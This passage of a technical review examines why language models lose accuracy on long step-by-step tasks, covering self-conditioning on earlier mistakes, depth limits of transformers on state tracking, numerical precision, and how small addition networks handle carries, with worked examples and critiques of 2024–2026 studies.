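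No run becomes more reliable, but the chance of a first error falls by more than three quarters because the difficult runs fail early and are no longer counted. The same effect could hide a real rise in risk, so a tester should estimate hₜ separately for each model and level of difficulty.

### Independent errors that look contagious

In the same invented runs, the error rate is 8.2% right after an error and 4.8% right after a correct step. The first figure is the chance of two errors in a row, 0.41% (the average of 0.01² and 0.09²), divided by the overall error rate of 5%. An error predicts another only because it is more likely to have come from a run in the difficult half.

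*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports a larger gap of this kind. The study covers twelve models and eight types of task. In the main task, the model has to turn one arrangement of up to 16 items into another by swapping neighbours, and write out the arrangement after each swap. The error rate was 8.9% after an error and 3.1% after a correct step. These rates presumably count only new mistakes. A correct swap applied to a wrong arrangement leaves it wrong, so if inherited errors counted, the first rate would be close to 100%.

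Guo and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely. But a mix of easy and hard runs could produce the same two figures without any such effect. For example, the figures would match if 78% of runs erred on 1% of steps and the other 22% erred on 11.4%. Differences of that size are plausible in a study with so many models and tasks.

Guo and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's error rate is 2% plus 0.1 percentage points for each step. If errors were otherwise independent, the error rate in a 60-step run would be 5.7% after an error and 5.1% after a correct step. That difference is much smaller than the measured gap, so the steady rise in errors is unlikely to explain the gap by itself.

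The same objection applies to the "error propagation rate" that *ReCAPA* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes for agents that carry out tasks in simulated homes and in Minecraft. This rate is the chance of an error k steps after an error, minus the chance of an error k steps after a correct step. In the invented runs it is 3.4 percentage points at every distance, whether k is 1 or 50. *ReCAPA* also measures how quickly the risk fades after an error. By that measure, the model in these runs would appear never to recover, although its mistakes have no effect on later steps.

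Comparing repeated runs of one model on the same problem would remove much of the difference in difficulty. Editing the context directly is better still, because the tester then decides which runs contain a mistake.

### A risk that rises with depth

The main argument of Guo and colleagues concerns hₜ rather than the effect of earlier mistakes. They propose that the chance of an error, given a correct history, rises in a straight line with depth:

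ε(d) = ε₀ + γd / L

Here ε₀ is the error rate at the start, γ is the rate at which attention deteriorates, and L is the number of steps over which attention remains usable. Only the ratio γ/L matters for the fit. Substituting ε(i) for hᵢ in the survival formula, and using the fact that 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), gives an upper limit on survival:

S(m) ≤ exp(−mε₀ − γm(m + 1) / 2L)

With the estimates for GPT-4o, the limit falls to 50% at about 22 steps. Measured accuracy also fell to 50% at about that depth. Accuracy was 87.5% on puzzles that need at most 10 swaps and 6.6% on those that need more than 50.

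This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Guo and colleagues fitted the parameters to the same accuracy curve. They acknowledge that they did not measure error rates after a correct history. Puzzles that need more swaps are also harder to plan, so accuracy could fall even if later steps were no less reliable. The grading software applied the model's swaps to the starting arrangement and checked only the final result, so a model could track the items perfectly and still fail by choosing the wrong swaps. Since the models wrote out every arrangement, counting first errors at each step would have given a direct estimate of hₜ.

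### Planting mistakes in a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested self-conditioning by editing the context in their running-total task. They used the version with one word per turn and no written reasoning, where each word stood for a random integer from −99 to 99. They measured turn accuracy from the model's own previous total, as in the last column of the first table.

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. The larger models kept going for many more turns. On separate tests of looking up a word and adding two numbers, accuracy stayed close to perfect. When the models received the integers directly and only had to maintain the total, accuracy declined slowly. The models therefore seem to struggle mostly with doing the lookup and updating the total together.

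To separate the effect of earlier mistakes from that of length, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones and controlled the share that had wrong totals. They always measured accuracy at turn 100, so differences between these tests reflect what the history contained. The model became less accurate as the share of wrong totals increased.

When the history was entirely correct, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, and those with over 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. But these models also became less accurate as the share of wrong totals in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning grows with size, perhaps because larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern their context contains. A model that starts near 100% can lose more accuracy, though, so a steeper drop doesn't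 necessarily mean it is more sensitive to mistakes.

The task makes this result harder to interpret because a model can find the new total either by adding to the previous one or by adding up all the words again. The two methods give the same answer unless the history contains a mistake. At turn 4 of the first table, a model that starts again would write 45, the correct total, but turn accuracy would count it as an error because 39 + 8 is 47. If planted mistakes led some models to start again, their measured accuracy would fall even if they calculated as well as before.

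Self-conditioning also cannot explain the first error in a run. Qwen3-32B's results over the first 15 turns imply an average hₜ of at least 4.5%, although the model was almost perfect on the first turn. The first turn is easier because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number. Totals also tend to move further from zero, typically reaching a distance of about 220 after 15 turns and 570 after 100. Harder additions may therefore explain some of the early rise in risk.

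### A task with nothing to inherit

A cleaner test uses steps that don't depend on earlier answers. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, asked models to rewrite a DNA sequence, swapping A with T and C with G. An early mistake doesn't change what any later letter should be. The more than 50 models tested averaged only 37.8% accuracy.

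Across the study's tasks, accuracy was much lower after earlier mistakes. When 15% of the preceding items were wrong, the next item was correct only about half the time. Differences in difficulty could explain this correlation too. In the DNA task, losing track of the position in the sequence could also contribute. The scoring compares letters by position, so a model that skips one letter of a random sequence will have about three quarters of the rest marked wrong, even if it pairs every letter correctly.

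Amit and colleagues therefore edited the answers directly. They kept the prompt the same, made some correct letters wrong or some wrong letters correct, and had the model generate the next letter again. They compared each result with the same model's output at the same position after the unedited answer, which removes differences in difficulty between problems. More mistakes in the context still led to more new ones, and adding mistakes increased new errors more than removing mistakes reduced them.

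This is stronger evidence for self-conditioning than the running totals, because the model could not have carried forward a wrong value. But it doesn't show why earlier mistakes lead to more. The model may be continuing a pattern of wrong answers, or it may use the letters it has already written to find its place in the sequence, in which case wrong letters would make the next letter harder to find.

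The share of mistakes in the whole answer had about twice the effect of the share in the last ten letters. In a 100-letter answer, a rise of ten percentage points means ten more wrong letters overall, but only one more among the last ten. If the effects are measured per percentage point, each recent mistake would therefore matter about five times as much as the average one. The result could still fit the second explanation, since a model would probably use recent letters to track its place.

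A similar experiment would work for long addition. If a model writes out the columns from right to left, including the carries, a tester could change one digit of the answer and leave the carry alone. The next column doesn't depend on that digit, so any loss of accuracy there would come from new mistakes rather than inherited ones.

### How much depends on length

Amit and colleagues estimated how accuracy changed with the length of the answer at a fixed share of earlier mistakes. They did not vary length independently of position. The estimated chance of a correct letter fell by 0.43, with 95% of this drop in the first 67 letters. Without the adjustment for mistakes, the drop was 0.50, so mistakes in the context explain only a small part of the early decline. The effect of length is bounded, as Amit and colleagues say, but it is large.

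Sinha and colleagues isolate the effect of length more directly by giving the model a correct history and comparing its accuracy at different turns. Smaller models were still less accurate at later turns. But the task also changes, from a plain lookup at turn 1 to additions with larger totals later. The largest models had near-perfect results, which suggests that 100 turns of correct text do little to reduce their accuracy. Length can still matter beyond that, since models that did well over 100 turns became less accurate when the task continued.

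When Guo and colleagues reduced the context window of Llama-3.3-70B from 128,000 tokens to 8,000, the depth at which it reached 50% accuracy only changed from 28 to 27. This shows that the size of the window doesn't determine where the model fails. The result provides little evidence about the effect of a growing context, because the model's answers averaged only about 1,400 tokens and would usually have fitted in the smallest window.

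They also examined attention entropy, which measures how widely an attention head spreads its weights. In five open models, entropy rose with each step and was negatively correlated with accuracy, at about −0.7. But entropy and errors both increase with depth, so they would likely be correlated even if one didn't cause the other. The researchers estimate that the rise in entropy would explain only about 11% of the growth in the error rate.

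The effect of added text may also depend on what the model has to remember. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) follows up the running-total experiments with Qwen3 models of the same sizes. The models had failed at the running sum but could maintain a counter that increased by one at every step. Adding blocks of text to the context harmed the counter far more than the processing of each item. This suggests that a longer context may make a model lose track of its state even if it can still perform single operations.

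### Why reasoning may help

Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. These models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results and may make them less likely to continue a pattern of mistakes. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models reasoned afresh at each turn.

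The models' written reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. If this reflects how they worked, they must have added up all the words again, so wrong earlier totals would not have affected them. But then their answers should have counted as errors under the stated definition of turn accuracy, because they did not follow from the previous total. The scoring in this experiment may have accepted the correct total instead. If so, a model without reasoning that added correctly to a planted wrong total would have been marked wrong for an inherited error. Publishing accuracy under both scoring rules for every history would show how much of the effect is real self-conditioning.

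Writing out reasoning does not by itself prevent the drop in accuracy, since Gemma 3 models told to think step by step still became less accurate after planted mistakes. Qwen3 had different training, and the Gemma histories included the reasoning from earlier turns, so comparing the models does not show which difference matters. Testing one reasoning model with and without its earlier reasoning in the context would isolate the effect of removing it.

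In 2025, GPT-5 and other reasoning models added up long lists in a single turn. Those results don't show whether one mistake makes the next more likely, because the context contained no earlier answers. Any mistakes that could influence later steps would be in the reasoning, which the test didn't check.

Sinha and colleagues tried two other remedies. Asking the models to check their previous total helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text soon filled the context window, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check. Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns worked better, and a shorter history gave higher accuracy. This method removes old mistakes and shortens the context at the same time, so the improvement could come from either change or both. It works only when the recent turns contain everything the model needs.

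There is evidence that reasoning doesn't always protect a model from earlier mistakes. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context reduced performance by 10% to 20%. The models' later reasoning was structured like the failed attempts. Neither outside feedback nor successful checking by the model itself removed the effect.

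This is consistent with the Qwen3 result because the two experiments test different situations. A model can copy the wrong method from a failed attempt at the same problem, but it can ignore a wrong running total, which is only a number. Cheng and colleagues therefore show that mistakes can steer a model towards particular errors, which is a narrower effect than making it less reliable at every kind of step.

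Earlier mistakes can also affect problems that a model normally solves. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports the correlation between a model's usual accuracy on each problem and its accuracy on the same problem after it has seen two wrong answers. On spatial reasoning problems, the correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1. For Gemma 2 9B, tested on science questions, it fell from 0.30 after two wrong answers to about zero after ten. These correlations measure whether the same problems remain the easier ones, and they would be perfect even if accuracy fell by 30 percentage points on every problem.

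### Mistakes outside the text

In the running-total task, a mistake exists only in the conversation, so correcting the text removes it completely. An agent that edits files or sends messages can also change things outside its context. Sinha and colleagues used existing annotations of failed agent runs to estimate that about 20% of failures on the GAIA benchmark, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, because the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. A difficult task or a faulty environment could also make an agent repeat mistakes, so these figures don't establish the cause.

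*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the original experiments had no environment outside the text. If an agent has saved a wrong value to a file, deleting the mistake from its history removes a bad example from the context, but also the evidence that the file needs correcting. A tester can separate the two effects by testing all four combinations of a correct or incorrect history with a correct or incorrect file. The effect of self-conditioning is then the difference in performance between a correct and an incorrect history when the file is the same.

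## Tasks that need more sequential steps than the network has layers

A model that fails at a long procedure may have learned the right method but carry it out unreliably. The procedure may also require more sequential steps than the model's layers can perform in one forward pass. More training might fix the first problem, while the second calls for a deeper network or for the model to write out intermediate results as text. In both cases accuracy can fall as the procedure gets longer, so a tester needs another way to tell them apart.

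### Five cups and a list of swaps

Suppose cups A to E stand in positions 1 to 5. A text lists three swaps and asks where each cup ends.

| Move | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| Swap positions 2 and 4 | C D E B A |

The order matters. If the first two swaps change places, the final arrangement is E D A B C.

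A simple program can track five items through a list of swaps by reading the list once and storing only the current arrangement, one of 120 possibilities. A transformer has no memory of this kind. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) point out in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that each new arrangement depends on the one before, so the network has to compute it in a deeper layer. A 32-layer network that follows one swap per layer runs out of layers after 32 swaps.

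*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that many practical tasks contain the same puzzle, including tracking the variables in a program or the objects in a story. Chess also contains it if each move is written only as a starting and target square. Standard chess notation, which also names the piece, may make the task easier.

### The limit on a fixed number of layers

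The formal result uses two classes of problems. TC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve if each gate can test whether at least k of its inputs are 1. NC1 contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, each with a limited number of inputs, can solve at a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most researchers believe that NC1 is larger, but nobody has proved it.

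*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that in one forward pass, a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 if the number of bits it uses for each value grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to precision far higher than is practical.

The five-cup puzzle is one of the hardest problems in NC1. If TC0 circuits could solve it at every length, they could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. If the classes differ, then for any fixed number of layers there is a length beyond which the transformer must get some lists wrong. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proves a version of this result that holds even when the network's width grows polynomially with the length of the list.

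Other tracking tasks are easier. The final position of a light switch depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, which a TC0 circuit can determine. The puzzle with four cups is also in TC0, even though the order of the swaps still matters. Five is the smallest number of cups that makes the puzzle as hard as any problem in NC1.

### Why written steps lift the limit

The limit applies to a single forward pass. If the model writes down the arrangement after every swap, each pass only has to apply one swap, which takes the same number of layers no matter how long the list is. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) explains that a circuit of fixed depth can also compute the next state of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A transformer with a suitable scratchpad can therefore carry out any computation in principle.

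A model may not use a state it has written down. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Thinking to choose a number and answer a user's guesses with "higher" or "lower". It chose 42 in its written reasoning, then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. This failure, observed in a single conversation, had nothing to do with the network's depth.

### What the limit does not explain

The theorem concerns inputs of every length, so a particular network may still handle the lengths that people test. A network can also use fewer layers than there are swaps by combining neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement, then combining pairs of those rearrangements, and so on. Eight swaps take three rounds of combining, and 128 take seven. If each round needed four layers, a 32-layer network could handle 256 swaps. A model that fails after 40 swaps has therefore not necessarily reached the limit set by its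 depth.

Mozer and colleagues note that training may not find such a solution even if one exists. In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, transformers with a fixed number of layers failed to learn to combine rearrangements, while a recurrent network, which updates a stored state at each token, learned to do so with one layer. But the transformers also did worse than recurrent networks on easier tracking tasks, to which the theorem doesn't apply, so the theorem can't explain all of their difficulty in learning.

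### Why addition is different

Carrying is also a kind of state tracking, with a state that is either 0 or 1. But only columns whose digits total 9 pass on an incoming carry. The carry into any column therefore depends only on the nearest column to the right that doesn't total 9, and a network can compute it from that column.

In 48365 + 21637, whether a carry reaches the leading digit depends on the nearest column to its right that doesn't total 9. That is the units column, which totals 12, so a carry arrives. The network can find this column with an attention lookup instead of following the carry through the three columns in between. Tracking cups as they are swapped has no such shortcut, because no swap makes the earlier ones irrelevant.

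In *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) use this idea to prove that a transformer of fixed depth and width can add two numbers of any length. Their construction writes the answer from the left, which is the harder direction, but groups digits into tokens from the right, unlike GPT-5's software. They also prove that a network of fixed size can add any number of numbers at once, so limited depth doesn't explain failures at long running sums either.

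Real models can fail on tasks well within these bounds. Feng and colleagues report that GPT-4o, told to answer without intermediate steps, correctly added two numbers of up to ten digits 96.3% of the time, but three numbers of up to nine digits only 38.5% of the time. A suitable transformer could do both, so the failures must come from what GPT-4o learned or how it represents the digits, for example the misaligned columns and approximate carries described earlier.

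### What low precision changes

The proofs for addition assume that the network can store values precisely enough. Feng and colleagues also consider networks in which each value has a fixed number of bits, however long the input is. The table shows how wide a network of fixed depth must be for n-digit numbers.

| Task | Precision grows with the logarithm of the length | Precision stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
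| Adding two numbers | Constant | In proportion to n² |
| Adding many numbers | Constant | More than any polynomial |
| Multiplying two numbers | In proportion to n² | More than any polynomial |

With fixed precision, the network can solve only problems in AC0, a class like TC0 but without gates that count. Circuits in AC0 can't determine whether most of their inputs are 1. A network that could multiply or add many numbers could be used to do this, so a fixed-precision network can't do either. These two results don't depend on an open conjecture, because mathematicians have proved the limit on AC0.

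To test the effect of precision, Feng and colleagues trained small transformers with three or five layers, using either a 32-bit format (float32) or a 16-bit one (bfloat16). These are their results for adding two decimal numbers.

| Digits | float32 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| 16 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| 24 | 99.2% | 97.4% |
| 32 | 99.2% | 94.1% |

At 32 digits, the lower precision produced about seven times as many errors. Rounding near a carry boundary is a plausible cause. In the example from Wen and colleagues' method, the carry potential was 1.0002 for one sum and 0.9999 for another, and only the first produces a carry. In bfloat16, both values round to 1. A network that stored the potential as a single bfloat16 value could not distinguish the two sums, but a network could use several values to represent the potential more precisely.

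The experiments don't show whether low precision made the procedure harder to represent or harder to learn, because each model used the same format in training and testing. If the bfloat16 model still made the errors when its weights were run in float32, rounding during the calculation would not be their cause.

Accuracy also fell much more in bfloat16 when the models added three binary numbers of about seven to ten digits. The theorem about adding many numbers doesn't explain this, because its proof applies only when the number of addends can grow, and adding three numbers takes just two ordinary additions.

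In another test, compressing Llama-3.1-8B to four bits with AWQ lowered its accuracy on sums of three longer numbers by nearly 20%. AWQ rounds the model's stored weights, whereas the theorem restricts the values that the network computes, so the result is weak evidence for the theorem. It is still a good reason to test a compressed model separately.

### Showing the state less often

*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turns the cup puzzle into Python sessions. Each command rearranges the values of five variables, and print statements occasionally reveal part of the current state. If the sessions printed the full state each time, the model could ignore all earlier commands.

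They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small transformer, on sessions with 64 commands and varied the spacing of the print statements from one command to four. When each command swapped two variables, accuracy fell quickly as the spacing grew. When each command could rearrange all five variables, the model did not learn the task. One passage limits this second failure to sessions with gaps between the print statements, but the paper is inconsistent on this point.

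With a longer gap between print statements, the model has to combine more commands, but in this experiment it also had fewer print statements to train on. A session has 64 print statements when one follows every command, and only 16 when one follows every fourth command. Training on four times as many of the sparser sessions would show whether having fewer print statements explains the drop.

The researchers also trained a transformer and two versions of DeltaNet, a recurrent network, from scratch. Each had about 280 million parameters. Training began with 8 commands and a print statement after each one, and progressed to 64 commands with a print statement after every eighth. The test used 128 commands with a print statement after every sixteenth. Across five training runs, only one version of DeltaNet tracked the variables reliably.

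The successful version could reverse a direction in its stored state, while the other could only keep or shrink it. A swap is mathematically a reflection, which requires reversing a direction. Siems and colleagues traced this ability to one head in layer 12. Tracking failed when they prevented that head from reversing directions, but the same restriction on any other head made no difference.

The transformer had 18 layers, and combining 64 commands in pairs takes only six rounds, so the theorem doesn't show that the task was impossible for it at the training lengths. The experiment is better evidence that transformers have difficulty learning a solution than that this one had too few layers.

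Some newer language models combine attention with recurrent layers, so a tester can't assume that the limits of transformers apply to them. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li et al., 2026) proves that these models can perform some tasks related to running code that neither kind of layer can perform alone. The paper's model includes the reversals, but the recurrent layers of Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear do not.

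### Failures with the state in full view

If the only difficulty were too many updates between written states, showing the full state after every command should solve it. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) tested this with CWM, a language model trained to predict each line that a Python program executes and the values of its variables afterwards. The programs rearranged five variables 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 times, and an answer counted as correct only if the entire final state was right.

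CWM's accuracy still collapsed beyond 64 steps. The first error was usually in the command. The model had the whole program in its context but sometimes wrote the wrong rearrangement for the next line. Every later state was then wrong, because applying a correct rearrangement to a wrong state can't correct it.

When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step and left the model to work out the state, accuracy at 128 steps was 90%, or about one wrong update in 1,200 if errors were independent. Most of the failures in long runs therefore came from miscopying instructions rather than misapplying them.

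Rahmani ran GPT-5 on the same programs, and its accuracy also fell as the programs got longer. The prompt restricted its output to the final values, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate GPT-5 would be if it wrote out every state.

CWM had a separate problem with text strings, and this problem appeared in much shorter programs. On CruxEval-O, a benchmark of 800 short programs, it predicted 85% of outputs correctly. Strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. On HumanEval, they made up 17% of the outputs and 44% of the wrong answers.

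To test whether longer chains of operations were responsible, Rahmani nested simple functions inside one another. CWM got all 70 problems right when it applied five functions to numbers, lists and other non-string data. For strings, he first selected 15 functions that CWM handled well individually, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. The second column of the table shows what accuracy would be if errors at that rate simply compounded.

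| Functions applied | Expected from compounding | Measured | After rewriting failed programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 75% | 78% |
| 3 | 87% | 58% | 63% |
| 4 | 82% | 39% | 43% |
| 5 | 79% | 25% | 28% |

Compounding explains only a small part of the decline. Rahmani blames tokenization, because the same characters can become different tokens depending on the text around them. For example, the separator "-." is a single token by itself, but that token doesn't appear when "a-.-.b" is tokenized, and CWM failed to split that string correctly.

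Rewriting the failed programs to show intermediate values, and in some cases individual characters, recovered only three to five percentage points. Tokenization may still be the main cause of the failures, since the rewriting covered only some string operations. But several functions also lengthen the string by repeating it or inserting separators, so later functions may fail because they have more text to process. Testing strings of equal length at every depth would distinguish between these explanations.

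### Varying how often the model writes the state

A tester can apply the same idea to any procedure with a known correct trace. In the cup puzzle, the tester gives the model the correct arrangement and a fixed number of swaps, then asks for the new arrangement without letting the model write intermediate steps. Repeating this with different numbers of swaps shows how many the model can combine in one pass. The table compares two invented models, one that makes independent errors and one that can't combine more than eight swaps.

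| Swaps between written states | 1% chance of a slip per swap | Limit of eight swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 100% |
| 8 | 92% | 100% |
| 16 | 85% | About 1% |
| 32 | 72% | About 1% |

If writing the state every eight swaps moves the failure from the ninth swap to a much later point, the original failure probably came from too many swaps in one pass. If accuracy depends on the total number of swaps and hardly changes with how often the state is written, unreliable steps are the more likely cause. A real model's accuracy may drop less abruptly than the table shows.

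Several controls make the result easier to interpret:

- Keep the total length of the text the same, because noise that accumulates in attention could also reduce accuracy in longer contexts.
- Switch off hidden reasoning. A reasoning model may write the missing states for itself, as models probably did when they completed very long running sums.
- Supply the next instruction at each step in some runs. If accuracy recovers, as it did for CWM, the model was losing its place in the list.
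- Include an easier task with the same number of states. Merrill and colleagues compared three tasks with 60 states each, one of which was adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 60. A model that fails equally on that task has a problem that the theorem doesn't explain.

The test also works for addition, where the tester can ask the model to write the carry after every column, after every fourth column or not at all. If writing the carry more often improves accuracy, the model can't reliably work it out across the longer gaps in one pass. Another transformer of the same depth might still learn to do so.

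## Small addition models and long carries

A transformer trained only on arithmetic can be small enough for researchers to examine every attention head and feed-forward layer. When such a model drops a carry, they can find out where and why.

### A network that carries only a short way

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez analysed one of the simplest addition models. It has one layer with three attention heads and adds two five-digit numbers, with one token per digit. It writes the answer from left to right and always gives six digits, so its answer to 11111 + 22222 is 033333. Its training covered fewer than two million of the 10 billion possible problems, so it could not have memorised the answers.

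The network computes each digit in the forward pass that outputs it. For a middle digit, one head adds the two digits in the same column. A second head determines whether the next column to the right totals less than 9, exactly 9, or at least 10. The third determines whether the column after that totals at least 10. The feed-forward part must then turn 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations into a digit. Quirke and Barez suggest that it stores the answer to each, though they did not test this step.

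The researchers tested the heads by disabling them one at a time and measuring the loss, which is low when the model gives the right digits a high probability. On sums without carries, disabling the head that adds the column raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while disabling either of the other two raised it only to 0.08. A loss of 0.05 corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the right digit, and a loss of 3.7 to about 2.5%.

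The network gets about 99% of sums right, and its failures involve carries that pass through several columns. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) followed up this work. Its July 2026 revision, retitled *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, reports that the one-layer network answers 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001.

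This answer follows from a simple rule, which is to add the two digits in each column, then add 1 if the digits in the next column to the right total 10 or more by themselves. The units total 11, so the last digit is 1. The tens total 9 and receive a carry from the units, which gives 0. The hundreds also total 9 but receive no carry, because the tens digits total only 9 by themselves, so the rule gives 9. The thousands receive no carry for the same reason, which leaves 0.

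For 48365 + 21637, the one-digit lookahead rule gives 69902 instead of 70002. It gets the units and tens right. It leaves the hundreds and thousands at 9 and the leading digit at 6, because the digits in the column to the right of each add up to only 9 and the rule misses the carry that starts in the units. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) reports a similar one-digit lookahead in large language models.

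The one-layer network in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* does more than this rule describes, because it also uses the column beyond the next one. If the next column totals exactly 9 and the column beyond it totals at least 10, the network adds a carry. It can pass a carry through one column that totals 9, but not through two in a row. This fits the training results, in which the network did well on sums like 45 + 55 and badly on sums like 445 + 555.

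| Sum | Next column only | Next two columns | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 + 46 | 001 | 101 | 101 |
| 555 + 446 | 0901 | 0001 | 1001 |
| 48365 + 21637 | 69902 | 69002 | 70002 |
| Failures on random five-digit sums | 17% | 1.4% | 0% |

The last row comes from counting the columns in which each rule goes wrong. When Quirke and colleagues tested a one-layer network on a million sums, it failed on 12,621, or 1.26%. If those sums were random, the two-column rule's prediction of 1.4% is close, while the simpler rule overestimates the failure rate more than tenfold. The small difference from 1.4% may come from the leading digits, for which the network used extra computation that Quirke and Barez could not fully explain. The answer 0901 doesn't fit the two-column rule, so it may be a better example of the simplest form of the failure than of the network's usual behaviour.

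Under either rule, the errors fit the operand account, because the digits of the sum predict them.

### A carry with three values

Quirke and colleagues describe an exact procedure for finding whether a carry will reach a column, however far away it starts. It first gives each column one of three values, using only the digits in that column:

- Yes, if they total 10 or more. The column sends a carry whatever arrives from the right.
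- No, if they total 8 or less. The column can't send a carry even if it receives one.
- Uncertain, if they total 9. The column sends a carry only if it receives one.

The procedure then combines the values of neighbouring columns. If the left value is "yes" or "no", the result is that value. If it is "uncertain", the result is the value to its right. The units column receives no carry, so "uncertain" there counts as "no". Once the procedure has included every column to the right, the result is a resolved carry, which is always "yes" or "no".

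Each digit of the answer is the last digit of the sum of the column's total and the resolved carry from the column to its right. For 555 + 446, the procedure works as follows.

| Column | Total of its digits | Value from the digits alone | Resolved carry it sends | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 | No | No | 0 + 1 gives 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 | Uncertain | Yes | 9 + 1 gives 0 |
| Tens | 9 | Uncertain | Yes | 9 + 1 gives 0 |
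| Units | 11 | Yes | Yes | 11 gives 1 |

With 444 instead of 446, the units would total 9, so none of the three columns would carry, and the answer would be 0999.

Kruthoff compares two-layer addition networks to a full adder, an electronic circuit that adds two binary digits and an incoming carry. In a simple chain of full adders, each adder may have to wait for its neighbour's carry. The three-valued method can classify all the columns before any carry arrives, which suits a transformer because it processes many positions at once.

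A two-layer model for five-digit addition starts calculating before it has processed all of the second number, whereas a one-layer model starts only after the equals sign. For 48365 + 21637, the two-layer procedure that Quirke and colleagues found would run as follows.

| Last token read | What the network works out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (hundreds digit of 21637) | Value of the hundreds column | Uncertain |
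| 3 (tens digit) | Value of the tens column | Uncertain |
| 7 (units digit) | Resolved carry from the tens | Yes |
| Equals sign | Resolved carry from the thousands | Yes |
| Equals sign | Resolved carry from the ten-thousands | No, so the first digit is 0 |

Each later pass adds one column to its resolved carry, which gives 7, 0, 0, 0 and 2, for an answer of 070002.

The researchers reached this procedure on their third attempt. Their first hypothesis used only the operations of the one-layer network, which included separate yes-or-no tests for a carry and for a total of 9. They abandoned it because the network seemed to have too few active parts at the positions before the first digit to run all those tests.

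The network also does some work twice. When it calculates the hundreds digit, it already has a resolved carry from the tens column, but activation patching showed that it first rechecks the tens digits by themselves. It uses the stored carry only if the two results differ. Using the stored carry every time would give the same answer. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the network learned the simple check early in training and added the correction for cascades later.

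### More layers and more cascades

A shortage of cascades in training doesn't fully explain why the one-layer network failed. Its training data already contained more cascades than random sums would, and Quirke and colleagues report that raising their share further made training faster but did not lower the loss. Using four or five heads in the single layer didn't help either, nor did spelling out "equals" to give the network more passes before it produced its first digit. A network with two layers of two heads also fell short.

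The smallest network that greatly reduced the loss had two layers with three heads each. After 15,000 training steps, half as many as the one-layer network received, it made no errors in a million sums.

The second layer probably matters because its heads can combine results that the first layer calculated at other positions. Heads in the first layer have access only to the tokens themselves, so a one-layer network must gather everything it needs about a carry in a single round of attention.

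Quirke and colleagues eventually trained 46 models on numbers of 5 to 15 digits, and enriched about 60% of the training data with difficult cases such as carry and borrow cascades. They included the one-layer network for comparison, and the other 45 models had two to four layers. Twenty-nine of the models made fewer than ten errors in a million problems on each operation they had learned.

| Operation and layers | Models trained | Fewer than 10 failures per million |
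|---|---|---|
| Addition, one layer | 1 | 0 |
| Addition, two layers | 15 | 13 |
| Subtraction, two layers | 7 | 2 |
| Both operations, two to four layers | 23 | 14 |

The two-layer addition models that missed this standard were the ones that added the longest numbers. The 14-digit model failed 199 times and the 15-digit model 10 times. Several models had no failures, though a model with a true failure rate of up to 3.7 in a million could plausibly have none by chance. Random sums contain few long cascades, so the researchers also wrote test problems by hand for the difficult cases they knew about, and kept those problems out of the training data.

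The enriched data and the second layer worked well together, but these results don't show how much the enrichment contributed, because the one-layer network was also trained on extra cascades. Training the same two-layer network with and without the extra cascades would measure their effect.

A model's design and amount of training do not guarantee that it will be reliable. Two of the six-digit subtraction models had the same number of layers and heads and the same amount of training, but different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training examples. One failed twice in a million problems and the other 3,889 times. The same happened with eight digits, where one model failed once and another 487 times. Testing one trained network therefore gives only weak evidence of how reliable another will be, even if they have the same design.

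### Borrows and minus signs

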